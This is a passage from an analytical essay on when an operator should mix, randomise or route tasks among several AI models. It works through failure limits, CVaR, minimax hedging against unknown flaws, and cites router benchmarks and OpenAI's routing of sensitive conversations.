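The mixture beats both models when successes are rare, but does worse than either when failures are rare. If 0 is the highest possible score and every model achieves it in more than 37% of tasks, all the relevant levels lie in the convex part and the operator should commit to one model.

Tatlı and colleagues illustrate the function with a procurement officer whose suppliers sometimes deliver very late because of strikes, weather or geopolitical shocks. They say that a β below 1 steers the officer towards suppliers with less risk of extreme delay, even at a slightly higher average cost. That is a tail-averse preference, but it is a reason to pick a safer supplier. If the score is the delay with a minus sign, extreme delays fall in the convex part and mixing suppliers makes them count for more. (If the officer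 instead minimises the distorted delay itself, extreme delays fall in the concave part. Minimising reverses the effect of curvature, so mixing still doesn't help.)

The shape reverses when β is above 1, and mixing can then score better than either model when failures are rare. Suppose β = 2, one model scores −100 in 1% of tasks and another scores −30 in 1.8%. Their values are −0.0101 and −0.0099, and a coin toss between them gets −0.0077. But the first model's mean is −1, so its failures count for only about a hundredth of what they would in an average. With β = 2, halving the chance of a rare failure divides its penalty by about four, so the mixture scores better because it makes each kind of failure so rare that it has almost no effect on the result. Tatlı and colleagues recommend a β above 1 when contracts guarantee compensation for catastrophic delays, which makes sense because someone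 else then bears the loss.

### Mixing image generators

Some mixtures of image-generating AI models have beaten single models in practice. In *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse*, Rezaei, Farnia and Li (2024) combined five generators trained on face photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The best single generator had an FID of 185.07. A mixture with weights of 25%, 40%, 1%, 8% and 26% reached 170.11, about 8% lower.

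FID uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. It then calculates the average of each feature, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance between the generated images and the real ones is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal of a matrix. If there were only one feature, this would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

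An example with one feature shows how a mixture can match real faces better than either generator alone. Suppose real faces have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One generator's faces average −0.8 and another's average 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each generator's distance from the real faces is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8. Taking half the faces from each generator gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the distance is zero. Each generator's faces are off-centre and too alike, but these errors cancel when the faces are pooled.

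Rezaei and colleagues explain that a single model gives the highest average image quality, and that the mixture's advantage comes from diversity. The mixture helps someone who wants a varied set of faces, but a single portrait still comes from one of the five generators, so mixing does not improve it.

A second score, the kernel inception distance (KID), shows the link with the Gini deviation. Its formula is

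E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where k measures the similarity of two images, X and X′ are generated images, and Y and Y′ are real ones. The first term is the average similarity between two generated images, so a lower KID rewards generated images that differ from each other. Like the Gini deviation, it depends on pairs of independent draws. When an operator mixes models, some pairs come from two different models, and these pairs can be more varied than those from either model alone.

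Rezaei and colleagues also use a score that measures only diversity, the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) mode count. It equals 1/E[k²(X, X′)] and estimates how many distinct kinds of image a collection contains. In one experiment they prompted the image model Stable Diffusion XL to act as three generators, one drawing only bulldogs, one only German shepherds and one only poodles. If the similarity k were 1 for two dogs of the same breed and 0 for two of different breeds, each generator would have a count of 1 and an equal mixture of the three would have a count of 3.

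They leave to future work the general conditions under which mixing helps. For two models and this diversity score, a mixture beats both models when two images from different models are less alike on average, as measured by k², than two images from either model alone.

A score like this also rises when images are different because they are wrong. Rezaei and colleagues address the problem by adding scores for realism. In that experiment, three of the four generators made faces and the fourth was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The realism scores are averages over images, so a single model would do best if they were used alone. Their weight in the combined score limits how much quality the operator gives up for variety.

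*Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* (Dibaei Nia and Farnia, 2026) repeated the face experiment with the same generators. The best single generator, StyleGAN-XL, had a Fréchet distance of 164.13, and the mixture reached 155.13, an improvement of about 5%. The method also beat the best single model on images of bedrooms. The absolute distances differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful. Farnia is an author of both papers, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

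Dibaei Nia and Farnia prove that the Fréchet distance is convex in the mixture weights. Because a lower distance is better, this corresponds to concavity on the scale used here, so a mixture can score better than any single model. They note that the best weights may leave out some models, but their theory for this criterion has to assume that the best mixture uses all of them.

The five face generators date from 2021 and 2022, and mixing would add less to a newer generator that covers the full range of real faces by itself. Still, the experiments give good evidence that mixing can improve a collection of images when variety is part of the goal, but little evidence about severe failures. One grossly wrong face in ten thousand would hardly change the averages and covariances of the whole collection, so a mixture could have an excellent FID and still produce such faces.

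### Variance and target distributions

Carrasco and Cholaquidis (2026), in *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients*, study two more criteria that can favour mixtures. The first is variance. If model k has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and the mixture's mean is μ, the mixture's variance is

Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)².

The first sum is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between them. Mixing adds the second sum, so a criterion that maximises variance may reward mixing.

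A mixture of two models has the highest variance only if the squared difference between their means exceeds the difference between their variances. Models A and B don't meet this condition, because their means differ by 2, so the squared difference is 4, while their variances differ by 18. An operator who maximised variance would therefore send every task to A, the model that produces the −100s.

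Carrasco and Cholaquidis are motivated partly by educational and clinical testing, where different patterns of responses reveal different abilities or levels of impairment. Variance is a reasonable goal there, because a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't distinguish between people. When answers are either right or wrong, the variance is m(1 − m), the same as the Gini deviation, and is largest when half the answers are wrong. An examiner has a good reason to want that result, but an operator who assigns real tasks to AI models doesn't.

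Their second criterion rewards a mixture for matching a target distribution. It uses the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the target is half 0s and half 1s. A model that always scores 0 and a model that always scores 1 are each at a squared distance of ½ from the target, but choosing between them with a fair coin matches it exactly.

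This criterion seems more adaptable to safety, because the operator can choose a target without severe failures. With the obvious target, a perfect score on every task, the squared distance is the average of the squared scores, which is the same squared-harm measure that favoured committing to B. A mixture can win only if the target includes some variation. An operator could choose a target that allows a few failures, but the criterion would then penalise a model for failing less often than the target.

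## The case for mixing, or routing by request, under a limit on failures

A limit on failures can give an operator a reason to mix models even if the operator doesn't value variety. Suppose one model is worth an average of 10 points per task and fails severely in 2% of tasks, while a safer model is worth 6 and fails severely in 0.1%. Both averages already include the harm from failures. An operator who maximises the average would send every task to the stronger model. But if a contract or regulator allows severe failures in at most 1% of tasks, the stronger model exceeds the limit, so an operator who uses only one model must choose the safer one.

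The safer model's failure rate is a tenth of the limit, so the operator can send some tasks to the stronger model and stay within the limit. If the stronger model gets a share w of the tasks, the overall failure rate is 2w + 0.1(1 − w) per cent. This reaches the limit when w = 9/19, or about 0.47.

| Share sent to the stronger model | Average value | Failure rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
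| 0% | 6.0 | 0.1% | yes |
| 25% | 7.0 | 0.6% | yes |
| 47% | 7.9 | 1.0% | yes |
| 75% | 9.0 | 1.5% | no |
| 100% | 10.0 | 2.0% | no |

The best permitted mixture has a mean value of 7.9 per task, compared with 6 for the only permitted single model. That is still below the best model's mean of 10, which no mixture can exceed. Value and failure rate both change linearly with the share of tasks sent to each model, so the operator can mix them to reach exactly the failure limit instead of having to accept the value and failure rate of one model.

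### A limit or a price

If the operator set a penalty for failures instead of a limit on them, mixing would have no advantage. Suppose each severe failure subtracts an extra p points. The stronger model is then worth 10 − 0.02p and the safer one 6 − 0.001p, and the two tie when p is about 211. The operator should always use the stronger model if the penalty is lower than that, and the safer one if it is higher. At the tie, every mixture does exactly as well as either model alone.

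The argument for mixing therefore depends on whether the limit is justified. A 1% limit treats a failure rate of 0.99% as fully acceptable and one of 1.01% as unacceptable, but few people think the harm differs that sharply. An operator who picked 1% as a rough way of saying that failures are bad would do better to estimate how bad they are and then choose a single model.

Limits make more sense when someone else imposes them, or when the operator can't compare failures with ordinary value. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020) give the second reason in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*. They argue that adding risk and average return together assumes a common scale, and ask how anyone would equate an increase in one with an increase in the other. But a limit still implies a comparison. An operator who moves from the stronger model to the mixture gives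 up 2.1 points per task to prevent one failure in every hundred tasks, which again comes to 211 points per failure.

### Whether stronger models fail more often

The example works only if the more valuable model is also the more dangerous one. If it were the safer one, the operator would use it for every request. The more capable model isn't necessarily the one that fails least, because a model that knows more may also guess more often when it doesn't know the answer.

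Suppose one model answers 90% of factual questions correctly, declines to answer 5% and gets 5% wrong. Another answers only 80% correctly but declines 18%, so it gets only 2% wrong. A wrong fact is seldom a severe failure, so an operator has to measure severe failures on the tasks at hand rather than assume that the best model overall has the fewest.

### How many models the best mixture needs

The operator's problem is a linear program, which means that the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. With K models, it is to

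maximise Σ wₖvₖ, subject to Σ wₖfₖ ≤ L, Σ wₖ = 1 and every wₖ ≥ 0,

where vₖ is a model's average value, fₖ its failure rate and L the limit.

The permitted weights form a shape with flat sides, and a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at one of the corners. At a corner, at least K of the conditions hold exactly. One is that the weights add up to 1, and the m limits can supply at most m more. The rest must come from weights equal to zero, so at least K − m − 1 weights are zero and at most m + 1 models receive any tasks. With a single limit, two models are enough, even if the operator has fifty to choose from.

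Several branches of bandit theory contain this rule. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves that under one limit the best policy is either the best arm, if the limit allows it, or a mixture of two. *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (2023) proves that m limits require mixing at most m + 1 options, whatever the set of options. In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013), each pull uses up resources, and the maximum is d arms for d resources. Time counts as one of those resources, as *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) explains, so one failure budget plus time again allows two arms. The rule also extends to constrained Markov decision processes, where each choice affects the situation for the next. An optimal plan there needs at most m random choices beyond a deterministic plan.

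A second limit can bring in a third model. Suppose running the stronger model costs 2 per task and the safer one 5, and the operator may spend 3 on average. The 9/19 mixture costs about 3.6, which is over the limit. The operator can meet both limits by adding a light model that is worth 3, fails in 0.5% of tasks and costs 1. The best mixture sends 44% of tasks to the stronger model, 39% to the safer one and 17% to the light one. It meets both limits exactly and is worth 7.2. An operator who looked at the light model alone would not have chosen it. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2023) studies how such limits change the learning problem, since the operator now has to identify the right combination of models instead of the best single model.

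The rule assumes that the operator knows both models' failure rates. Suppose the operator knows the safer model's rate but knows only that the stronger model fails in at most 4% of tasks. Planning for 4% cuts the stronger model's share from 47% to 23%. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) uses this construction in a proof. It mixes the best policy with an action known to be safe, giving the best policy as much weight as pessimistic estimates allow.

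### Shares matter more than dice

The mixture meets the limit only on average. It produces an average of ten failures per 1,000 tasks, and if failures are independent, there is a 42% chance of more than ten. *Logarithmic regret bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) likewise explains that the linear program limits the expected use of each resource, which is a weaker requirement than always staying within budget. If a contract counts actual failures and the operator wants at most a 5% chance of exceeding ten, the average failure rate has to fall to about 0.62%. The stronger model's share is then 27% and the average value is 7.1.

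Choosing a model at random for each task makes this slightly harder, because the shares vary. In 1,900 tasks the stronger model should get 900, but random draws typically miss that number by about 22. The 2015 paper proves that an operator who knows the best weights, but uses them to make a new random choice each round, loses an amount that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. Sending exactly nine of every nineteen tasks to the stronger model avoids this loss, so the limit is a reason to divide the tasks but not to do so at random.

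### Limits on CVaR

The linear-programming rule fails if the limit is on CVaR, because a mixture's CVaR isn't the weighted average of its models' CVaRs. Suppose the worst 5% of tasks must average at least −32. Models A and B from the running example both pass, at −20 and −30, but their equal mixture scores −37 and fails. Giving A any share of the tasks between one seventh and seven tenths breaks the limit. An operator who approved each model separately and then spread tasks among them could therefore break the limit even though every model met it.

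If every model breaks a CVaR limit, every mixture of them breaks it too, because no mixture has a higher CVaR than its best model.

Mixing can still help when one model meets the limit and another doesn't. Suppose the average score on the worst 1% of tasks (the CVaR) must be at least −40. Model B passes at −30 and model A fails at −100, but A has the better mean over all tasks. Sending one seventh of the tasks to A and the rest to B brings the CVaR to exactly −40 and raises the mean from −3, the figure for B alone, to −2.7.

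In the setting that Kagrecha and colleagues study, the aim is the best mean under a CVaR limit. A would be a "deceiver arm" in this setting, because it has a better mean than any permitted arm but breaks the limit. They define the optimal arm as the best single arm that satisfies the limit, and count every pull of a deceiver as a mistake. This is right if the limit applies to each model separately. If it applies to the operator's pooled results, their definition excludes the better mixture.

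### When the operator can see the task

In every mixture so far, the chance of using each model does not depend on the task. An obvious objection is that nobody should choose a model at random when the request shows which one to use.

Suppose half of the tasks are routine and half are delicate. The stronger model fails in 0.5% of routine tasks and 3.5% of delicate ones, which still averages 2%. The safer model fails in 0.1% of both. On either kind of task, the stronger model yields 10 points of value and the safer model yields 6. Moving a task to the stronger model therefore always gains 4 points, but it adds 0.4 percentage points of risk if the task is routine and 3.4 if it is delicate, so the operator should move the routine tasks first. Once all of those have moved, the 1% failure limit leaves room to move 41% of the delicate tasks too. The average value is then 8.8, compared with 7.9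 for the blind mixture at the same failure rate.

In general, the operator should score each task by the value gained per unit of added risk, and send tasks above a threshold to the stronger model and tasks below it to the safer one. The operator needs to choose at random only for tasks exactly at the threshold. In the example these are the delicate tasks, which all have the same score, so the score can't divide them. A finer score would remove these ties. If the stronger model's risk varied evenly from 0% to 4% across tasks, the operator would send it every task with a risk below about 2.8%, which is 70% of them, without choosing any at random.

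The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics has the same form. It identifies the test that detects the most real effects for a given limit on the rate of false alarms. This test reports an effect when the probability of the data with the effect, divided by their probability without it, exceeds a cut-off. It uses chance only when the ratio equals the cut-off. Added failures here correspond to false alarms, and added value to detections.

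Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved a version of the rule for language models on a budget. For each query, the operator picks the model with the highest

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost,

where λ is a price chosen so that the average cost meets the budget. If models tie, the operator picks the cheapest of them with a fixed probability γ and the most expensive otherwise. In their example, one model costs 0.9 and is better at mathematics, while another costs 1 and is better at code. At λ = 1 they tie on generic queries, so only those queries go to a lottery, with 70% for the cheaper model.

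The cost in this rule could also be the probability of a severe failure, with λ as the penalty for each one. In the example with routine and delicate tasks, the right penalty is about 118 points. The two models then score equally on delicate tasks, and the stronger one scores higher on routine tasks.

Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, derive the same kind of rule without the lottery, under a mild technical condition. They also describe "Pareto-random routing", which chooses between models at random without looking at the request. If the budget B lies between the costs c₁ and c₂ of two models, the more expensive model gets a share of (B − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁) of requests. Using the failure rates of 0.1% and 2% as the costs and the 1% limit as the budget gives 9/19 again.

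Routing by request does better only if the scores are informative. If the operator's classifier had the labels backwards and sent the stronger model all the delicate tasks and 41% of the routine ones, the failure rate would be nearly 1.9%, almost double the limit. The blind mixture stays at 1% however the dangerous tasks are distributed, as long as the models' average rates are right. The best argument for a lottery over a router is that a lottery requires only one failure rate per model rather than a reliable estimate for each request.

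### How language-model routers have performed

Most of the evidence on routers concerns money rather than failures. For the early benchmark *RouterBench*, Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) collected about 405,000 answers from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, each with its cost and a quality score. They plotted each model by average cost and quality, and noted that choosing randomly between two models can reach any point on the line joining them, depending on the probabilities used. Their baseline, the "Zero router", is the best such random choice at each cost, and any worthwhile router should beat it.

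One router predicted each model's quality from the most similar past queries, and another used a small neural network. Both beat the lottery on only two of six sets of questions, did about the same on two and did worse on two. But on 800 real queries to a search company, every router clearly beat the lottery. The routers picked up cues such as "2024" and sent time-sensitive questions to models with web access. Information about the task helped when it was easy to read from the request and made a large difference to which model was best.

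Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs*, later found a much larger gap on the same benchmark. Measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against cost, their router scored 0.711 and the Pareto-random lottery 0.517. The comparison may understate how well a lottery can perform. The lottery's accuracy peaked at 0.545, while three of the routers peaked at 0.794, probably by sending every request to the most accurate model, which a lottery with the full budget would also do.

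A deployed router receives an answer only from the model it calls. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router called BaRP under the same restriction in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*. For each request, BaRP takes in the text and the user's chosen balance between quality and cost, and outputs a probability for every model. During training it draws models at random from these probabilities, solely to keep learning about all of them. In use it always picks the most probable model.

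BaRP averaged 73.6% on five kinds of task it had trained on, against 70.9% for always using the largest model. The whole advantage came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which BaRP scored 43.0% against 29.2%. On the other four, the largest model's average was slightly higher. On three kinds of task BaRP had not trained on, all of the gain also came from one question-answering set, HotpotQA. BaRP's clearer benefit was that it cost about a seventh as much as the largest model.

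Newer benchmarks also show modest gains in quality from routing. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. The best router was about 4% more accurate than the best single model, GPT-5, and could match its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter, which uses its own pool of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as using one fixed model for each dataset, so knowing the broad subject of a request may provide most of the benefit.

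In that test, two of the leading routers were right on only 23% to 25% of the hardest queries, the 12% that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly. Routers could help most on these queries, because a wrong choice of model is most likely to produce a wrong answer, but they usually miss the few models that would succeed.

Small changes in wording can also change which model a router chooses. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, altered queries in five ways, from adding typing errors to rewriting them completely, without changing their meaning. On RouterBench's full set of models, a language model acting as the router sent only about 60% of the altered queries to the same model as the originals. Routers that relied on similar past queries were very accurate with a set of artificial specialist models, but their accuracy fell to near-random levels when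 the wording changed. These specialists had perfectly sharp boundaries, and Huot and colleagues expect a milder effect with real models. Still, a threshold gives little protection if a typing error can put a dangerous request on the wrong side of it.

None of these results measures severe failures directly. The benchmarks average scores for correctness or quality, so a router could raise its average while making the worst outcomes more common. *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which extends routing tests to models that handle images, surveys the earlier benchmarks. Of the benchmarks it describes, RouterArena has the broadest set of measures. These cover accuracy, cost, latency, robustness and how often the router picks the best model, but not how severe the errors are.

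### Routers with guaranteed failure rates

Some recent routers start from a limit on failures. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), an ACL workshop paper, describes a router that chooses between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which costs about 24 times as much. It defines a failure as a case where Mixtral is wrong and GPT-4 would have been right. The method has three steps.

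1. *Score the queries.* A simple statistical model estimates from the text of each query how likely it is that the cheap model will be safe to use.
2. *Test possible thresholds on fresh data.* For each threshold, they count the failures among the queries above it and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, with 90% confidence.
3. *Pick the lowest threshold whose upper bound is within the limit.* Queries above it go to the cheap model and the rest go to GPT-4.

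They compared this with the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the observed rate within the limit, with no margin for error.

| Test | Limit | Method | Queries sent to the cheap model | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30% | with margin | 37% | 28.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30% | no margin | 60% | 31.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 20% | with margin | 90% | 19.1% |
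| General knowledge (MMLU) | 20% | no margin | 93% | 19.6% |

The usual practice exceeded the failure limit on mathematics. Adding the margin prevented this, but far fewer queries then went to the cheap model. These figures come from one split of the data, so they illustrate the guarantee but don't test how often it holds. The guarantee also assumes that future queries resemble the calibration data.

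Limits of 20% and 30% are very loose for severe failures. With a limit of 1%, the same calculation requires at least 230 calibration queries above the threshold, with no failures among them. With a limit of 0.1%, it requires about 2,300, roughly twice the size of the whole calibration set for mathematics.

In *RACER*, Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead call several models for the same query. Their method takes the scores from any router and selects every model that scores well enough. It then combines the answers, for example by majority vote, or declines to answer if no model qualifies. They set the cut-off on calibration data so that the chance of missing every correct model stays below a chosen level, on average over calibration sets. With seven models and four benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.6 percentage points higher than with the underlying routers and 5.0 points higher than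 with the best single model. The method also used up to 58.6% fewer calls than asking all seven models.

RACER resembles an investor's portfolio more than a lottery, because several models contribute to each answer. But its guarantee covers only the selection of models. The chosen group may include a correct model that is outvoted by wrong ones, so an operator with a limit on wrong answers would need to calibrate the final answers as well.

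### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has deployed routing by request on a large scale. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. OpenAI trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct.

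OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of the user's choice. It said that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better in its tests. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced a test of this system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it decided message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics were broader than the acute distress mentioned in the original announcement.

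According to TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*, OpenAI later redirected the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a model built for quick replies. None of these announcements involves choosing a model at random. OpenAI changes models based on the content of a message, as the threshold rule recommends. As the switch to GPT-5 Instant illustrates, the operator also has to judge which model is safer for a given kind of request, and may revise that judgement.

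### Users who draw the riskier model

In the blind mixture, a user whose task goes to the stronger model faces a 2% chance of severe failure, while a user whose identical task goes to the other model faces 0.1%. The first user could reasonably object to bearing twenty times the risk because of a random assignment.

One reply is that everyone faced the same 1% chance before the draw. The stronger model is also worth more on average, even after counting its failures, so the user who draws it may be lucky. This reply works best when users receive the value as well as the risk, and is much weaker if the operator keeps most of the gains.

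Choosing a model at random for each task also evens out the risk among regular users. If failures are independent, a user with 100 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one severe failure under the mixture. If the operator instead assigned each user permanently to one model, the chance would be 87% for users of the stronger model and 10% for users of the safer one. Fewer users would have any failure under permanent assignment, 46% instead of 63%, because the failures would be concentrated on the same people. Someone with only one important task does not benefit from this averaging.

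Routing by request has fairness problems too. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that their guarantee covers all routed queries together, so queries on a particular topic may fail more often than the limit allows. The results from Huot and colleagues also raise the concern that two people who ask the same question in different words may get different models, without having had an equal chance of the better one.

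In the example with routine and delicate tasks, though, routing is fairer than the blind mixture. The mixture fails in 0.3% of routine tasks and 1.7% of delicate ones, while the threshold rule fails in 0.5% and 1.5%. An operator who finds the remaining gap unacceptable can apply the 1% limit to each kind of task separately. All the routine tasks still go to the stronger model, but only 26% of the delicate ones do. The average value falls from 8.8 to 8.5, still above the blind mixture's 7.9.

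## The case for mixing when nobody knows which model is dangerous

An operator can't apply a limit on failures without knowing roughly how often each model fails, which may be impossible to find out when failures are rare. A model that completes 1,000 test tasks without a severe failure could still fail in 0.3% of tasks, and testers can miss a flaw if it appears only in conditions they didn't try. The operator may then suspect that one of two models is dangerous without knowing which.

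In this example, the earlier failure rates for models A and B no longer apply, and there are two possible scenarios. In the first, A has a hidden flaw and loses 100 points on every task, while B loses nothing. In the second, B has the flaw and A loses nothing.

| Share of tasks sent to A | Average loss in the first scenario | Average loss in the second scenario | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
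| 75% | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Committing to either model risks an average loss of 100 per task, while an equal mixture has an average loss of 50 in both scenarios. The operator can get the same effect without randomising by alternating between the two models.

The advantage of mixing disappears if the operator can say how likely each scenario is. With a 40% chance of the first scenario, A's expected loss is 40, B's is 60 and the equal mixture's is 50, so the operator should commit to A. With even odds, all three tie at 50. Mixing hedges against not knowing the odds, but once the operator has settled on them, it can't have a lower expected loss than the best single model.

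### Weights that equalise the scenarios

The two flaws may not be equally harmful. Suppose A loses *a* per task in the first scenario, B loses *b* in the second, and A gets a share w of the tasks. The average loss is wa in the first scenario and (1 − w)b in the second. Raising w makes the first scenario worse and the second better, so the worst case is mildest where the two are equal:

wa = (1 − w)b, which gives w = b/(a + b) and a loss of ab/(a + b).

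If A's flaw causes a loss of 100 and B's causes a loss of 25, A should get 20% of the tasks. The average loss is then 20 whichever model is flawed, compared with a worst case of 25 for B alone. The more harmful model gets the smaller share, and the relative gain from mixing shrinks as the two losses become more unequal. The shares depend on the sizes of the losses, so they change whenever an update affects how badly a model can fail.

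In general, both models may lose something in both scenarios. If A loses a₁ and a₂, and B loses b₁ and b₂, the equalising share is

w = (b₂ − b₁)/((a₁ − a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)).

Mixing has a lower worst-case loss than either model alone only if A's largest loss is in the first scenario, B's is in the second, and the other model loses less in each. If A loses 30 in the first scenario and 35 in the second, while B loses 10 and 90, both have their largest loss in the second. The operator should then commit to A, even though B loses less in the first.

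John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 explains why equalising works. It concerns games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the operator plays against an imaginary opponent who picks the scenario to cause as much harm as possible. Suppose the flaws cause losses of 100 and 25, and the opponent picks the first scenario with probability p. A's expected loss is 100p and B's is 25(1 − p). These are equal at p = 20%, when the expected loss is 20 whichever model the operator uses. The opponent can therefore force an expected loss of at least 20, and the operator's mixture guarantees one of at most 20. Von Neumann proved that these two limits always match when both players have finitely many options and can mix them.

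Whatever the odds that each model is the dangerous one, the mixture guarantees the loss that the best single model would have at the least favourable odds. An operator who believed the least favourable odds were the true ones would have no reason to prefer the mixture.

### A range of probabilities

An operator who doesn't know the exact odds may still have a range in mind. The standard theory for this case comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989). It starts from another version of Ellsberg's puzzle, with two urns of 100 balls each. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to name. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the first urn for each colour implies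 that each has less than a 50% chance in the second, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference by supposing that people consider a whole set C of probability distributions and judge each option f by the worst of them:

J(f) = the minimum, over P in C, of E_P[u(f)],

where u(f) is the utility of the result and E_P is its average under P. The best option is the one with the highest minimum, hence "maxmin". If every mix of colours is possible, a $100 bet on the second urn has a minimum expected payoff of $0, which a coin toss raises to $50, much as it helped in the earlier urn game. Howard Raiffa suggested using a random device to reduce such uncertainty in 1961, according to *Randomize at your own Risk*.

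Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the maxmin rule from axioms about preferences, most of them standard. One less usual axiom is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Another is certainty independence, which means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference between them. The standard independence axiom extends this to mixing with any third option, including one that does well exactly where one of the two original options does badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention the objection that the standard axiom ignores hedging. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy their own axioms exactly when the maxmin rule, for some set C, describes those preferences.

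The proof doesn't show that anyone ought to accept uncertainty aversion, which more or less assumes that hedging is worthwhile. It also doesn't settle whether randomising still protects anyone once the coin flip has selected a model.

Under this rule, mixing helps only when the operator is so uncertain that the range of plausible probabilities extends to both sides of the point at which the models tie. In the original two-scenario example, that point is 50%. If the probability of the first scenario lies between 30% and 60%, the worst expected loss is 60 for A, 70 for B and 50 for the equal mixture, so mixing is best. If the range is 10% to 40%, the worst expected losses are 40, 90 and 50, so the operator should commit to A. Even a vague reason to think that A is safer may therefore be enough to justify committing to it.

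### When both models can fail at once

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the methods that engineers and planners have built on this kind of worst-case reasoning. These methods look for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", the family of distributions that fit the available information. Whether mixing helps depends on which failures this set allows to happen at the same time.

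So far, we have assumed that only one model could have the flaw. If we add a third scenario in which both models lose 100, the worst case is 100 whatever the weights, so mixing no longer reduces it. If both models lose only 60 in the third scenario, the equal mixture's worst case is 60, which is still better than the worst case of 100 from using one model.

The hedge also fails if the operator sets each model's worst case separately. Suppose tests show that A's average loss is at most 80 and B's is at most 100, and nothing links the two. The worst case for a mixture is then

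max[w × loss of A + (1 − w) × loss of B] = 80w + 100(1 − w).

Each loss can reach its maximum regardless of the other, so the worst-case total is the sum of the two maximums. This sum is a weighted average of 80 and 100, so its lowest value is 80, which the operator gets by sending every task to A. If the operator knows that at most one model has a flaw, the worst case is instead the larger of 80w and 100(1 − w), where w is the share of tasks sent to A. These are equal when A gets five ninths of the tasks.

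| What the operator knows | A alone | B alone | Equal mixture | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one model has a flaw | 80 | 100 | 50 | 44, with 56% of tasks sent to A |
| Each model has its own upper limit | 80 | 100 | 90 | 80, with every task sent to A |

The second row applies to an operator who has only a separate safety report on each model. That operator should choose the model with the lowest limit. To justify mixing, the operator needs information that links the models. For example, the operator might know that someone tampered with one company's training data, but not which company's.

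Delage and colleagues give a business example in which a manager must choose one of five projects, each of which pays either a low or a high amount. The odds are nominally even, but the true odds may be worse. The total shift in the odds across the projects is limited to just enough to make any one of projects 3, 4 and 5 certain to pay its low amount. The manager gets the best worst-case average by choosing at random among these three projects with the following weights (amounts are in millions of dollars).

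| Project | Weight | Average at even odds | Low amount | Fall in the mixture's average if this project is sure to pay its low amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.73 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.65 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 23% | 3.06 | −0.51 | 0.82 |

The weights make the three possible falls almost equal, as the equalising rule requires. The mixture's worst-case average is 1.48, while the best single project, project 1, guarantees only 0.50. (Delage and colleagues name project 5 as the best, but their figures give −0.51 for it.) If all three projects could go wrong together, the same mixture would average −0.17, and the manager should choose project 1.

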